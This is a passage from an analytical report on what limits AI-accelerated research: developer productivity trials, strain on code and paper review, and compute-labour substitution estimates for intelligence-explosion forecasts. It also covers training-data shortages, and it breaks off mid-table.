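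The estimate is less robust to doubts about the code itself. When Kwa assumes that AI speeds up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code, the gain falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 times. AI may also use more lines to do the same thing. If AI-era code is 1.83 times as long, a rough figure from ten developers in an earlier METR experiment, the real increase in code is 4.4 times and the gain is about 2 times. Researchers may also write code that adds little, or spend more time coding because it has become fun. Kwa still considers about 2.5 times a reasonable estimate, but notes that others at METR disagree.

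### Code that nobody has time to read

Anthropic's figure counts merged code, whether or not anyone read it closely. An engineer who used to spend five hours a week reviewing colleagues' code would need forty hours to give eight times as much code the same attention. Unless many more people took up reviewing, reviewers must have become faster, checked less or handed some of the checking to software. Anthropic has described human review as a new bottleneck. *AI agents are great at writing new code* (Hale, 2026), a report for the technology site TechRadar, also calls reviewing the next bottleneck.

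Each way of saving attention has a drawback. If engineers read only the riskiest changes, someone or something must first identify those changes correctly. If they rely on automated tests, they catch only the kinds of failure those tests cover. An AI reviewer can read everything, but it may miss the same kinds of error as the AI that wrote the code. Kwa adds that code may become even more bloated once researchers have no time to read it, which would make later human review harder.

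The same shortage of attention affects attempts to measure output. Epoch AI, a research group, analysed the public repository for Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. For each merged change, three AI models estimated how long an experienced engineer would need to reproduce it without AI. On a small but growing share of working days, one contributor produced work estimated to take more than 24 hours by hand. A colleague who reads code five times as fast as they write it would need about five hours to review that work.

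### How fast developers are, and how fast they feel

In 2025, before AI agents took over most coding, METR tested whether AI saved experienced programmers time. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had high standards. The developers listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for each task. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

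The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. Afterward, the developers still believed that AI had cut their time by 20%. Outside experts were also wrong, with 34 economists predicting a cut of 39% and 54 machine-learning specialists predicting 38%.

Checking AI's output contributed to the slowdown. On tasks where AI was allowed, screen recordings showed that developers spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. If a task that takes 100 minutes without AI takes 119 with it, 9% is about 11 minutes, or more than half of the extra time. AI also saved some time on writing code and searching for information, so checking cannot fully explain the slowdown. Becker and colleagues also point to the developers' deep knowledge of their projects, much of which AI lacked.

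The developers' forecasts correlated fairly well with how long tasks took, at about 0.6 both with and without AI, but they were wrong about how much time AI would save. One possible reason is that using AI takes less effort, as some of them reported, and easy work may feel fast.

These results come from AI tools that are now well over a year out of date. METR (2026) began a follow-up in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. AI reduced the time per task by an estimated 18% for the returning developers (confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase) and 4% for the new ones (from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase).

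Both figures probably understate the benefit. Some developers refused to take part because they would have to do half of their tasks without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks that they did not want to do without AI, and one completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, may also have put people off. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models speed developers up materially but that this kind of trial no longer measures the effect reliably.

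Some evidence suggests that the missing tasks were ones where AI helps most. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a speed-up of 6% overall, but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. Developers seem by then to have had some idea of where AI would help, even if they could not say how much.

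METR has also tried methods that do not require anyone to give up AI. METR (2026) used an AI model to judge 5,305 records of coding sessions by seven of its technical staff, and estimated that AI sped up their tasks by a factor of 1.5 to 13. This estimate covers only work people chose to give to AI, including work they might otherwise have skipped, so it does not mean that staff became up to 13 times as productive.

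METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported that AI made them three times as fast, but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how the question was worded. One possible explanation is that people use AI to build things that are quick to make but not very important. Even the lower figures may be too high. METR examined seven respondents who had reported at least tenfold gains on two or more questions. It could inspect public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the value. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier misjudgement, reported smaller gains than any other group.

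### What misjudged speed does to forecasts and adoption

Forecasts of takeoff often start from what AI researchers say about their own productivity. The developers in the 2025 trial overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5 (1.19 divided by 0.8). If respondents to METR's survey made the same mistake, a reported doubling in value would be a gain of about a third. Cunningham and colleagues use a logarithmic scale to judge whether acceleration sustains itself, and on that scale a gain of a third counts for less than half as much as a doubling. The error may well be smaller now that people have more experience with AI, but nobody has measured it recently in a comparable group.

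The same problem can affect safety decisions. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR found that the company's survey of how staff used its model provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of the small sample, the framing of the questions and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers. If staff misjudge how much the model speeds up their work, a company that relies on such a survey could miss a real acceleration or report one that isn't happening.

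Overconfidence probably makes people adopt AI sooner. The median respondent in METR's survey would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because the salaries are estimates, but it fits with developers' reluctance to work without AI even when paid to do so. People can want a tool because it makes work more pleasant, whether or not it makes them faster. Early adoption gives them practice and may eventually produce the gains they imagined. But a manager who believes output has tripled may plan too little time for review. Conversely, anyone who still relied on the 2025 slowdown result would probably adopt AI too late.

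### Limits on research papers

Research papers also have too few people to check them. Researchers post papers on arXiv, a free online server, often before peer review, and volunteer moderators screen them. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, explains that people could only write papers so fast, so moderators had to restrain only a few of them. AI has removed that limit. ArXiv received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Those 40,363 submissions led to almost 9,000 support tickets, more than one for every five papers.

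On October 1, 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month in all fields. Rejected papers count toward the limit because moderators have already spent time on them, according to a Chinese report on the rule (闻乐, 2026). 闻乐 also writes that arXiv complained about "salami papers", in which authors split one piece of research into several thin publications.

Submissions rose anyway, to a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That is 4% more than in September, compared with the roughly 3% a month needed to double in two years. One month is too little to judge the rule by, since submissions vary with the academic calendar. But there are reasons to expect a modest effect. Most of the growth may come from people who submit only one or two papers a month. As the blogger telescoper (2026) points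 out, the limit also applies only to the person who submits a paper, so members of large collaborations can take turns submitting.

Avasthi (2026) objects that arXiv is letting volunteers' time determine how much science enters the record. Researchers with AI agents and automated laboratories can get from a question to a result in days, and a monthly quota applies regardless of the quality of their work. The quota does disadvantage unusually productive researchers, but they can still do the research and put several results into one paper, which would also save moderators time. An AI company that keeps its findings to itself does not need arXiv. The rule may therefore slow the public exchange of ideas more than it slows research inside such companies.

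Boboris calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI.

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, adopted rules for its 2027 meeting in response to AI. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says AI lets people write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problem, the field or why anyone cares. The organisers worry about too many submissions, more mediocre ones, and talks by authors who cannot answer basic questions about their own results.

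Some of the rules limit the demands on reviewers' attention. A new cap allows each person to appear on at most five submissions, and authors must give their names. Submissions are public, so reviewers can use AI without breaching confidentiality, but they must still judge the work themselves and use AI only as support. STOC received about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years. Its organisers expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, and its public list shows 1,665. The programme committee has 99 members, so if three of them read each paper, each member would have about 50 to read. Outside reviewers share this work, but their time is also limited.

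STOC also requires authors to submit every paper to arXiv before the conference deadline, which was November 2. Under arXiv's limit of two submissions per calendar month, someone who began on October 1 could personally submit at most four papers by then. They would need a co-author to submit another to reach the conference's limit of five.

Another rule concerns whether authors understand their paper. They must record a 20-to-30-minute video in which at least one of them explains it. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow AI to help with slides and editing, but a human author must give the talk and be visible. Reviewers do not have to watch the video, but if they do and the talk is poor, they may reject the paper for that reason alone, without considering its technical merits.

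### Proofs that a machine can check

In mathematics, the wish for a correct result can be separated from the wish to understand it. In a proof assistant such as Lean, an author writes a proof in a formal language, and a small program checks that every step follows from the rules. Readers then have to trust the checking program rather than the person or AI that wrote the proof. They also have to confirm that the formal statement means what the author claims, but this usually takes far less reading than checking the proof by hand.

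The Kepler conjecture holds that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the way grocers stack oranges. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998 that relied on long computer calculations. Twelve referees worked on it for years and reported that they were 99% certain it was correct but could not check everything. Hales then led a project to write a proof that a computer could check completely. The project took more than a decade, finishing in 2014, and removed the remaining doubt. AI can now do much of that kind of work, so machine checking could become routine.

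Machine checking would not give people everything they want from a proof. In 1994, the mathematician William Thurston wrote about the computer-assisted proof of the four colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough for any map. He thought the proof was controversial because mathematicians wanted to understand why the theorem was true, and that the controversy had little to do with doubt that the proof was correct. STOC's video rule reflects the same wish and applies to every submission, including any with a machine-checked proof.

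Most code and most empirical research are harder to check this way. Engineers can prove that a program meets a formal specification, but someone has to write the specification and decide whether it describes what users need. In empirical research, a proof can't show whether an experiment was worth running.

### Attention, over-trust and the wish to understand

People's limited attention slows progress as long as they keep checking to the same standard. Lowering the standard has no immediate downside, so it is tempting when a lot of work is waiting to be checked.

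When people trust automated output too much, they stop checking it without ever deciding to. Psychologists call this automation bias. People miss a problem because an automated system did not flag it, or follow the system's advice despite evidence that it is wrong. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick demonstrated both errors in a 1999 experiment with a simulated flight task. Participants who had a very reliable but imperfect automated aid missed events that it failed to report, and some followed its wrong advice even though accurate instruments contradicted it. Participants without the aid did better at the monitoring task.

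In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2023), Neil Perry and colleagues found that participants with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, yet were more likely to believe that their code was secure. The assistant used an early model. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but that does not necessarily solve the problem, because people have less reason to stay alert when errors are rare.

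People can be wrong about AI without this kind of over-trust. The developers in METR's 2025 trial overestimated how much time AI saved them, but they rejected most of its suggestions and produced work of similar quality with and without it. Their projects had strict reviewers, which may have helped.

Automation bias speeds up work in the short run, but its long-run effect depends on how much delay the missed errors cause. A bug in an internal dashboard may never matter, while an error in the code that runs an AI company's experiments could waste months of research. A company can test for this by planting known errors in code and counting how many its reviewers catch. If review takes half as long and reviewers catch just as many errors, AI has eased the bottleneck, but if they catch fewer, at least some of the time saved has come from weaker checks.

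A preference for human understanding slows progress even when human attention is plentiful and the output is correct. More reliable AI does not remove this preference, although AI that explains results well could make it easier to satisfy. People want to understand a result partly because understanding helps them see where it fails and what to try next. How much the preference slows progress depends on who can insist on it. STOC can demand explanations because researchers want the prestige of presenting there. An AI company racing its competitors has more reason to use a training method that works even if nobody understands it.

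## Computing power for experiments: estimates from four AI companies

A company willing to use a training method that nobody understands still has to find out whether the method works. Theory rarely settles this in machine learning, so researchers train one model with the method and one without it, compare the results, and repeat the test with larger models if the method looks promising. Each test uses computing power. If hardware stays fixed while AI multiplies the number of researchers, they will produce ideas faster than they can test them, unless the extra researchers learn more from each experiment.

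Researchers with more time could partly make up for limited computing power by discarding weak ideas before testing them, designing comparisons that take fewer runs, or stopping failing runs early. Nobody knows whether such savings could keep up with a workforce that grows a hundredfold. The first attempt to measure this used data from four AI companies and produced two opposite answers.

### How far thinking can replace testing

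The elasticity of substitution, σ, which described earlier how easily code replaces other work, can also describe how easily research labour replaces experiments. Let K be the compute available for experiments, L the amount of research labour, and γ the weight of compute, between 0 and 1. The standard formula with a constant elasticity gives effective research effort as

F = [γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

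The formula breaks down when σ is exactly 1, and F = K^γ × L^(1−γ) takes its place.

Suppose the weights are equal, compute stays at 1, and labour rises from 1 to 100. With σ = 0.5, the exponents inside the brackets are −1, so F = 1/(0.5 + 0.5/100), or 1.98. More labour shrinks only the second term, so F can never pass 2. With σ = 2, the exponents are ½, so F = (0.5 + 0.5 × 10)², or about 30, and F keeps growing without limit as labour increases.

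| σ | Effort with 100 times the labour | Effort with 100,000 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 3.7 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 0.9 | 7.5 | 56 | 512 |
| 1 | 10 | 316 | None |
| 2 | 30 | About 25,000 | None |

Economists call two inputs complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1. The table shows that whether σ is 0.9 or 1 makes little difference to a company with a hundred times the labour, but with 100,000 times the labour, the company would get more than five times as much effective research at σ = 1 as at σ = 0.9.

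*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) examines how σ affects a takeoff on fixed hardware. If σ is above 1, progress can keep accelerating after full automation as long as r, the return to research effort, exceeds 1. If σ is below 1, compute eventually caps research effort, and progress keeps accelerating only if better algorithms make further ideas easier to find, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

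When σ is exactly 1, extra labour counts only in proportion to its weight. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimate the weight of compute at about two thirds, based on its share of research spending. That leaves about a third for labour, so r has to exceed about 3 instead of 1. Their central estimates of r, between 1.2 and 1.9, are all below that threshold.

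### What the companies bought as compute got cheaper

Whitfill and Wu inferred σ from the way companies responded to prices. Between 2014 and 2024, compute became much cheaper relative to the wages of AI staff. A company that can easily use compute in place of labour should respond by buying much more compute per employee, while a company that needs the two in fixed proportions should not. If companies keep their costs as low as possible, the formula above implies that

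ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/p) + a constant,

where H is the number of staff, w the average wage and p the price of a unit of compute. Whitfill and Wu fitted this line to their data, and its slope is their estimate of σ.

The data consist of 27 observations, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Headcounts come from the business database PitchBook and include staff who do no research. Some wages come from financial statements, and the rest from job adverts, salary websites and similar sources. Outsiders did not know how much compute the companies used for research, so Whitfill and Wu divided each company's estimated training compute by three. They took this ratio from a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024 and applied it to all four companies in every year.

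The estimated σ is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. This means that when wages doubled relative to the price of compute, companies used about six times as much compute per employee. If this estimate is right, compute and labour are strong substitutes, and a shortage of chips would not necessarily stop a software intelligence explosion.

Whitfill and Wu then tried a second specification, because experiments may have to grow along with the models they are meant to improve. It uses the number of experiments near the size of the largest models that a company can run, rather than the amount of compute, which in practice means adding the company's training compute to the regression. The estimate of σ drops to −0.10 (standard error 0.18). A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, hiring more researchers without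 running more large experiments would achieve nothing.

A simplified example shows how the same purchases can support both answers. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, and companies respond by using 30 times as much of it per employee. Use per employee has risen by more than the price has fallen, which implies a σ of about 1.5. Now suppose the largest training runs grew a hundredfold over the same period. An experiment the size of the largest run then costs ten times as much as before, and companies can run only 0.3 times as many per employee. The number of experiments per employee has fallen by less than their price has risen, which implies a σ of about 0.5. Which estimate is right depends on whether researchers can still learn what they need from experiments that are small compared with the latest models.

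The regressions cannot settle this. Adding training compute changes the estimate completely, which should not happen if the first specification is correct. But the second specification relies on worse data. Whitfill and Wu set research compute at a third of training compute throughout, so the number of large experiments a company can run never changes in their data. They acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong.

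Most of Whitfill and Wu's other checks preserve the contrast. With DeepMind alone, where the wage data are best, the estimates are 2.30 and −0.01. But when they calculate compute prices differently, the first estimate falls to 0.89, which would make compute and labour weak complements. They describe this as qualitatively similar to the main result. In practice it is similar, since the ceiling with equal weights would be more than 300 times the original effort, but by their own conditions, compute would still eventually stop the acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu themselves, call the findings inconclusive.

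### The assumed ratio of research to training

Later evidence suggests that research takes far more than a quarter of development compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) attributes only about $500 million of this to the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and other development work. Whitfill and Wu's training figures come from a database of notable models, so they mostly reflect final runs. Their ratio implies that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on final runs, but the 2024 estimates imply that it spent about nine times as much on research as on final runs.

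The news report may be correct. It gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, but outsiders don't know how OpenAI separates the two, and "training" may well include many experiments. Spending also overstates how much computation research uses, because experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do.

An error of this kind would not affect σ if it were the same every year, because multiplying all the research figures by the same number raises the constant in the regression but does not change the slope. Differences between companies need not matter either, because Whitfill and Wu give each company its own constant. Denain and Wu find, for example, that final runs took 22.6% of development compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI.

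A ratio that changes over time is a bigger problem, and OpenAI's has changed since the end of the period Whitfill and Wu studied. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* reports that OpenAI's final training run shrank from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5, while its projected spending on development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. During the decade Whitfill and Wu studied, the ratio may have moved the other way, if companies enlarged their biggest training runs faster than their total supply of compute.

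In that case, research compute grew more slowly than Whitfill and Wu assumed, and both their estimates are probably too extreme. In the simplified example, if compute per employee had grown 15-fold instead of 30-fold, the two values of σ would be about 1.2 and 0.8 instead of 1.5 and 0.5. They would still fall on opposite sides of 1, but the practical difference would be much smaller.

### The case for small experiments

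In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson argues that compute is unlikely to be a tight limit early on. He is responding to sceptics who take their value of σ from other industries. One estimate for American manufacturing is 0.7, which implies that unlimited AI researchers could speed up software progress by a factor of only five or six. Davidson finds a limit below ten implausible and gives several reasons why AI research should be more flexible than manufacturing.

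Some of these reasons concern the evidence. Economists usually estimate σ from cases where the ratio of labour to capital changed by a factor of about two, while a software intelligence explosion would change it by many thousands. Most estimates also cover short periods. If a factory suddenly has twice as many workers, they get in each other's way, but over time its managers can reorganise production to use them. Fast AI systems might reorganise research in days. The estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them cleverer. In a survey Davidson cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best.

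Davidson's other main argument is that experiments need less computing power as algorithms improve. If an algorithm becomes twice as efficient, researchers can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability with the same chips. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* also points to this effect. Researchers could then run more experiments as a takeoff progressed, even if they got no more chips.

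However, companies would also use the better algorithms to train stronger models. As Chan and colleagues note, an efficiency gain that helps experiments and full training runs equally doesn't change how many full-sized experiments a company can run. Davidson replies that researchers may be able to extrapolate from experiments that use an ever smaller share of a company's compute. He also argues that if large experiments had been the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed over the past decade, because training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute.

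The first reply is the important one, and it has some support. Researchers already use scaling laws, formulas fitted to small training runs, to predict how larger ones will perform. The second reply is weaker than it looks, because a worldwide shortage of large experiments doesn't mean the leading companies ran short. In 2024 OpenAI spent $4.5 billion on development outside final training runs, enough for up to 900 experiments each costing 1% as much as all the final runs combined.

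Davidson thinks σis most likely between about 0.83 and 1, which would mean that compute matters little until research labour has grown enormously. But Davidson gives only a 10–40% chance that software alone will increase effective training compute 100,000-fold within a year.

### Improvements that only show at scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that the most important algorithmic improvements did not work equally well at every size, so small experiments may not be enough to find them. An earlier study had estimated that algorithms for training language models became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for this gain by removing improvements from a small modern model and measuring how much more compute it then needed to reach the same performance. Most improvements reduced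 the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and all those tested reduced it by less than a factor of ten combined.

They then compared LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes. The LSTM is an older design that processes text one step at a time, while the transformer, introduced in 2017, underlies today's language models. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Extrapolating this trend to the compute typical of notable models in 2023 implies a gap of several hundred times.

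The other improvement that depended on scale was a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training data. Together, the two account for a gain of about 1,300-fold by 2023, out of the 3,360-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues can explain. Everything else they included contributed a factor of only about 2.6.

The history of that rule shows that small experiments can be useful but can also mislead. OpenAI researchers derived a rule from scaling laws in 2020, and DeepMind researchers corrected it in 2022. According to Gundlach and colleagues, later work traced the mistake partly to the small size of the first experiments. The two rules perform almost equally well in the range that the OpenAI team tested and diverge only in larger runs, so the team had little chance of noticing the problem in its own results. The correction also came from runs smaller than the models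 it was meant for, but this time the extrapolation worked, after researchers had used more compute and better methods.

Gundlach and colleagues warn that researchers could overlook a major improvement because it seems modest, or even harmful, in a small test. Henry Josephson, a research manager at the University of Chicago's XLab, similarly concludes in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025) that the improvements that help most at scale need the most compute to find and validate. The transformer is an imperfect example of this danger because it was already far ahead in the small tests, which also showed its lead growing. Small experiments would have picked the right design but underestimated how much it mattered.

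The largest models in these scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of leading models, so the figures for 2023 are long extrapolations. They are also sensitive to how the LSTM scales, which few researchers have studied. Gundlach and colleagues did not test changes in training data or the reasoning methods developed since 2023.

Cunningham and colleagues add that developers may have found algorithms suited to large scale because they expected to have more compute every year. With a fixed supply, they would have a reason to look for algorithms that get more out of small runs, as academic laboratories already do. Past dependence on scale may therefore overstate how much fixed hardware would slow a takeoff. But there may be few such algorithms to find, and we cannot tell from historical data because no leading developer has worked under a fixed supply for long.

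### Experiments that could settle the question

Ho and Whitfill propose two kinds of test. One would randomly assign researchers different compute budgets and compare how much they discover. The other would check how often algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones. Both have practical problems. For example, testing whether an improvement still works at the largest scale requires a training run of that size, which only a few companies can afford.

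Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomly varying labour and compute across teams inside AI companies. Because that is expensive, they also propose using AI agents instead of human researchers, or asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

The agent version is becoming practical. *RSIGym* (2026) is an environment in which an AI agent improves a model on a fixed budget, and experimenters can change the budget without changing the task. *TasteVal* (2026) compares the research taste of AI systems with that of human experts. An AI system chooses and interprets experiments, while a separate agent writes the code. Each run gets 40 hours on a single advanced chip, so a good score depends on using limited compute well.

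Two 2026 papers suggest that extra compute helps current agents only up to a point. *Identical Runs, Different Results* compared runs with the same agent and model, and found that those that used more of their compute budget scored higher, with a correlation of 0.55. The correlation was much weaker among runs that had used more than three quarters of the budget. Budget use was not random, so some of the correlation may arise because agents keep going when their search is going well. *ResearchGym* found that agents' progress typically levelled off after about nine hours, after which they used more of their compute on retries, debugging and repeating similar experiments.

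METR (2026) compared the returns to spending on AI agents and on people to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, and found that returns to agents fell faster. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agent's progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars had been spent on running it and its experiments. Judging by interviews with contributors, human labour cost about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed.

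In these studies, agents seem to run out of good ideas before they run out of compute. That is weak evidence about a future with many excellent AI researchers, because compute could become the scarce input once the agents improve. Most of the studies also let thinking and experimenting grow together, but estimating σ requires changing one while the other stays fixed. *AIRA_2* (2026), for example, calculates that the best number of agents rises by a factor of about 1.4 when chip time doubles. No published study from 2026 appears to have varied only one input with human researchers or inside a leading AI company.

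### What managers decide

Researchers have to run experiments to learn how an untested design will perform, and an AI researcher needs the same chips for them as a human researcher does. The need for experiments is physical, so changing people's minds would not remove it. But managers decide who gets the chips and which ideas to test, and those decisions depend on what they believe and want.

OpenAI's figures for 2024 give a rough idea of how much more compute research could get if a company divided its compute differently. About 90% of OpenAI's development compute went to something other than final training runs. Cancelling every final run would have increased research compute by at most 11% and left the company with no new models to release. Diverting the $1.8 billion it spent on running models for users would have increased research compute by 40%, but the company would have lost most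 of its revenue.

The choice of ideas probably leaves more room for improvement. If one in ten tested ideas works, and better selection raises this to one in five, the same chips yield twice as many improvements. Selection depends largely on research taste, but managers might also favour an idea because a senior colleague proposed it, or because they have heard that a rival is using it. Such habits would waste compute for psychological reasons. There seems to be no public study of how common they are in AI companies.

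The available evidence shows that companies can change their priorities quickly, though it doesn't show why. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that the share of its research compute devoted to internal AI coding grew 100-fold in six months. OpenAI's managers must have come to value AI coders more highly, but the AI coders had also improved. Epoch AI thinks market pressure probably discouraged OpenAI from doing a larger training run for GPT-5, which would have taken more time and compute.

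If secrecy makes companies repeat one another's experiments, those that copy the leaders should need less compute for research. Denain and Wu looked for this effect in the share of compute that goes to final training runs, which should be higher at companies that copy more. MiniMax fits this prediction and Z.ai does not, and three companies are too few to show whether sharing results would save much compute.

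Managers' beliefs also affect the estimate of σ. Whitfill and Wu assume that companies choose the cheapest combination of staff and compute. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if companies do not, their spending reflects what they believe each input is worth. During the years in the data, many AI developers became convinced that larger models would keep getting better. If that conviction led them to buy more compute than their research needed, the estimate of 2.58 overstates how well compute can replace people. A survey of managers would have the same weakness, since it would record their beliefs. Randomly assigning budgets to the same managers' teams would show whether those beliefs were right.

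## Training data beyond what people have written

Even with enough computers, a company can only train a model to do something if it has suitable data. The data can be examples of people doing the task, or scores for the model's own attempts at it. Most of the knowledge in language models comes from text that people had already put on the internet, but that text is limited and contains little about many skills AI still lacks.

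Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (September 8, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of data shortage. A company is short of quantity if it needs more of what it already has, such as more coding exercises of the same difficulty. It is short of quality if its examples teach the right skill at too low a standard. It is short of coverage if its examples leave the skill out. For instance, thousands of finished financial models do not show how an analyst builds one. Tom Davidson is probably the author, since the paper mentions its author's earlier forecasts and writing on compute bottlenecks.

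### The supply of text

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues compared the growth of training datasets with the growth of the web in *Will we run out of data?* (2022). Their 2024 update estimated that datasets were growing about 2.4-fold a year and text on the web by 0% to 10%. The largest datasets then held around 10 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Epoch AI puts the usable stock of public text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. At the same growth rate, a dataset of 10 trillion tokens would reach about 330 trillion in four years, so developers would use up the stock around 2028. A stock ten times as large would last less than three years longer.

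Chan and colleagues use this projection to warn that internet text will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of AI progress. Forethought replies that a software intelligence explosion would not need more text. Software progress means reaching the same ability with less compute and less data, and researchers can reuse the same data across experiments. A company with fixed hardware could not process vastly more text anyway.

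This reply deals with quantity, but Forethought concedes that improvements that only help in larger training runs are a related problem. If software progress would be half as fast without growth in training compute, the estimate of r also halves. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 would become 0.6 to 0.95, too low for progress to accelerate. Forethought counts this problem as a shortage of compute, but it still threatens the forecast.

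### How much past progress came from better data

Estimates of r come from past software progress, which includes better data as well as better algorithms. Epoch AI therefore calls the usual name, "algorithmic progress", something of a misnomer. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), the AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that data accounts for a large part of this progress. Alibaba's Qwen3 performs far better than Meta's older Llama 2, though the two have almost the same design and training method. Millidge attributes the difference almost entirely to larger datasets that closely match the tasks models are tested on.

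Millidge admits that he is arguing from experience, without detailed evidence, and proposes training old and new designs on old and new data with the same compute. A small experiment of this kind has since been run with public designs and datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training about 12 times as efficient, and better designs made it about 3.7 times as efficient. The models were tiny, and careful selection of data may matter less for large ones. Cunningham and colleagues also cite contrary work by Ho and others, who argue that most algorithmic progress helps models get more out of the same data.

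If Millidge is right, past progress is a less reliable guide to a takeoff. Developers improved their data largely by filtering human writing and paying experts to produce more, and neither method can raise quality far beyond what experts can do. Millidge also came to expect slower progress towards human-level AI, because a system that needs experts to cover every skill exhaustively seems to lack some basic ability to learn.

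### Why Forethought expects acceleration anyway

Forethought expects AI to overcome the gaps in its training data by inventing a better way to learn. Today's language models train on at least 100,000 times as many tokens as a person ever processes. A system with human sample efficiency, meaning it could learn a skill from as few examples as a person needs, would need only about as much data on a job as a new employee does. In Forethought's scenario, AI researchers find such a method by working on digital tasks inside a data centre, and companies then apply it to the rest of the economy.

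Forethought argues that learning algorithms transfer well between domains, although trained models transfer badly. This is its answer to sceptics who doubt that a method developed on digital tasks would work elsewhere. A network trained on chess cannot play Go, but AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind algorithm that learns by playing against itself, mastered both. Engineers developed the transformer for text, and it also works for images and sound. Evolution shaped human learning for life on the savanna, and people now use that ability to learn string theory. AI companies would have an advantage over evolution, because they could measure how well a method transfers and keep adjusting it.

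The distinction is sound, but the examples don't establish the argument. AlphaZero had exact rules and a clear winner in both games, and it could play millions of practice games. Transformers can learn from images, but they need a great many. Neither example shows that a method that learns quickly from code would also learn quickly in a hospital. Human learning is better evidence, but it shows only that such a method exists, not that AI would find it within months. Forethought is unsure how much the sample efficiency of language-model training has improved.

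Forethought accepts that two other problems would slow a software intelligence explosion, one of which is that data quality becomes harder to raise above the level of human experts. Companies can reach that level by collecting the best of what people already know, but to go further, AI has to create better examples than any person could, perhaps by thinking about a problem for a long time and then training on the answer. This should be possible because checking an answer is often easier than finding it, but creating the examples uses scarce compute.

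The other problem is that little has been written about a new technique. AI learned to work with transformers from millions of posts, tutorials and programs that people wrote. If AI invents a replacement, there will at first be only a few AI-written papers about it, and today's models learn poorly from so little. So AI could match people at using the old techniques but fall behind them at using the ones it invents. It could write the missing tutorials itself, but that also takes compute, and models often learn less from AI-written text than from human writing.

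Forethought argues that these problems make every step harder by about the same amount, so they slow progress without stopping it from accelerating. In Forethought's example, AI would take four months to go from human level to somewhat above it, and one more month to reach superintelligence. If data problems made each step 50% longer, the steps would take six months and one and a half months. Forethought would be surprised if these problems more than doubled the length of the intelligence explosion.

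### Whether the handicap stays the same

The conclusion depends on the handicap lengthening every step by the same factor. The table adds a third step to Forethought's example and compares other patterns.

| Effect of data problems | First step | Second step | Third step |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 months | 1 month | 0.25 months |
| Each step takes 50% longer | 6 months | 1.5 months | 0.4 months |
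| Each step takes two months longer | 6 months | 3 months | 2.25 months |
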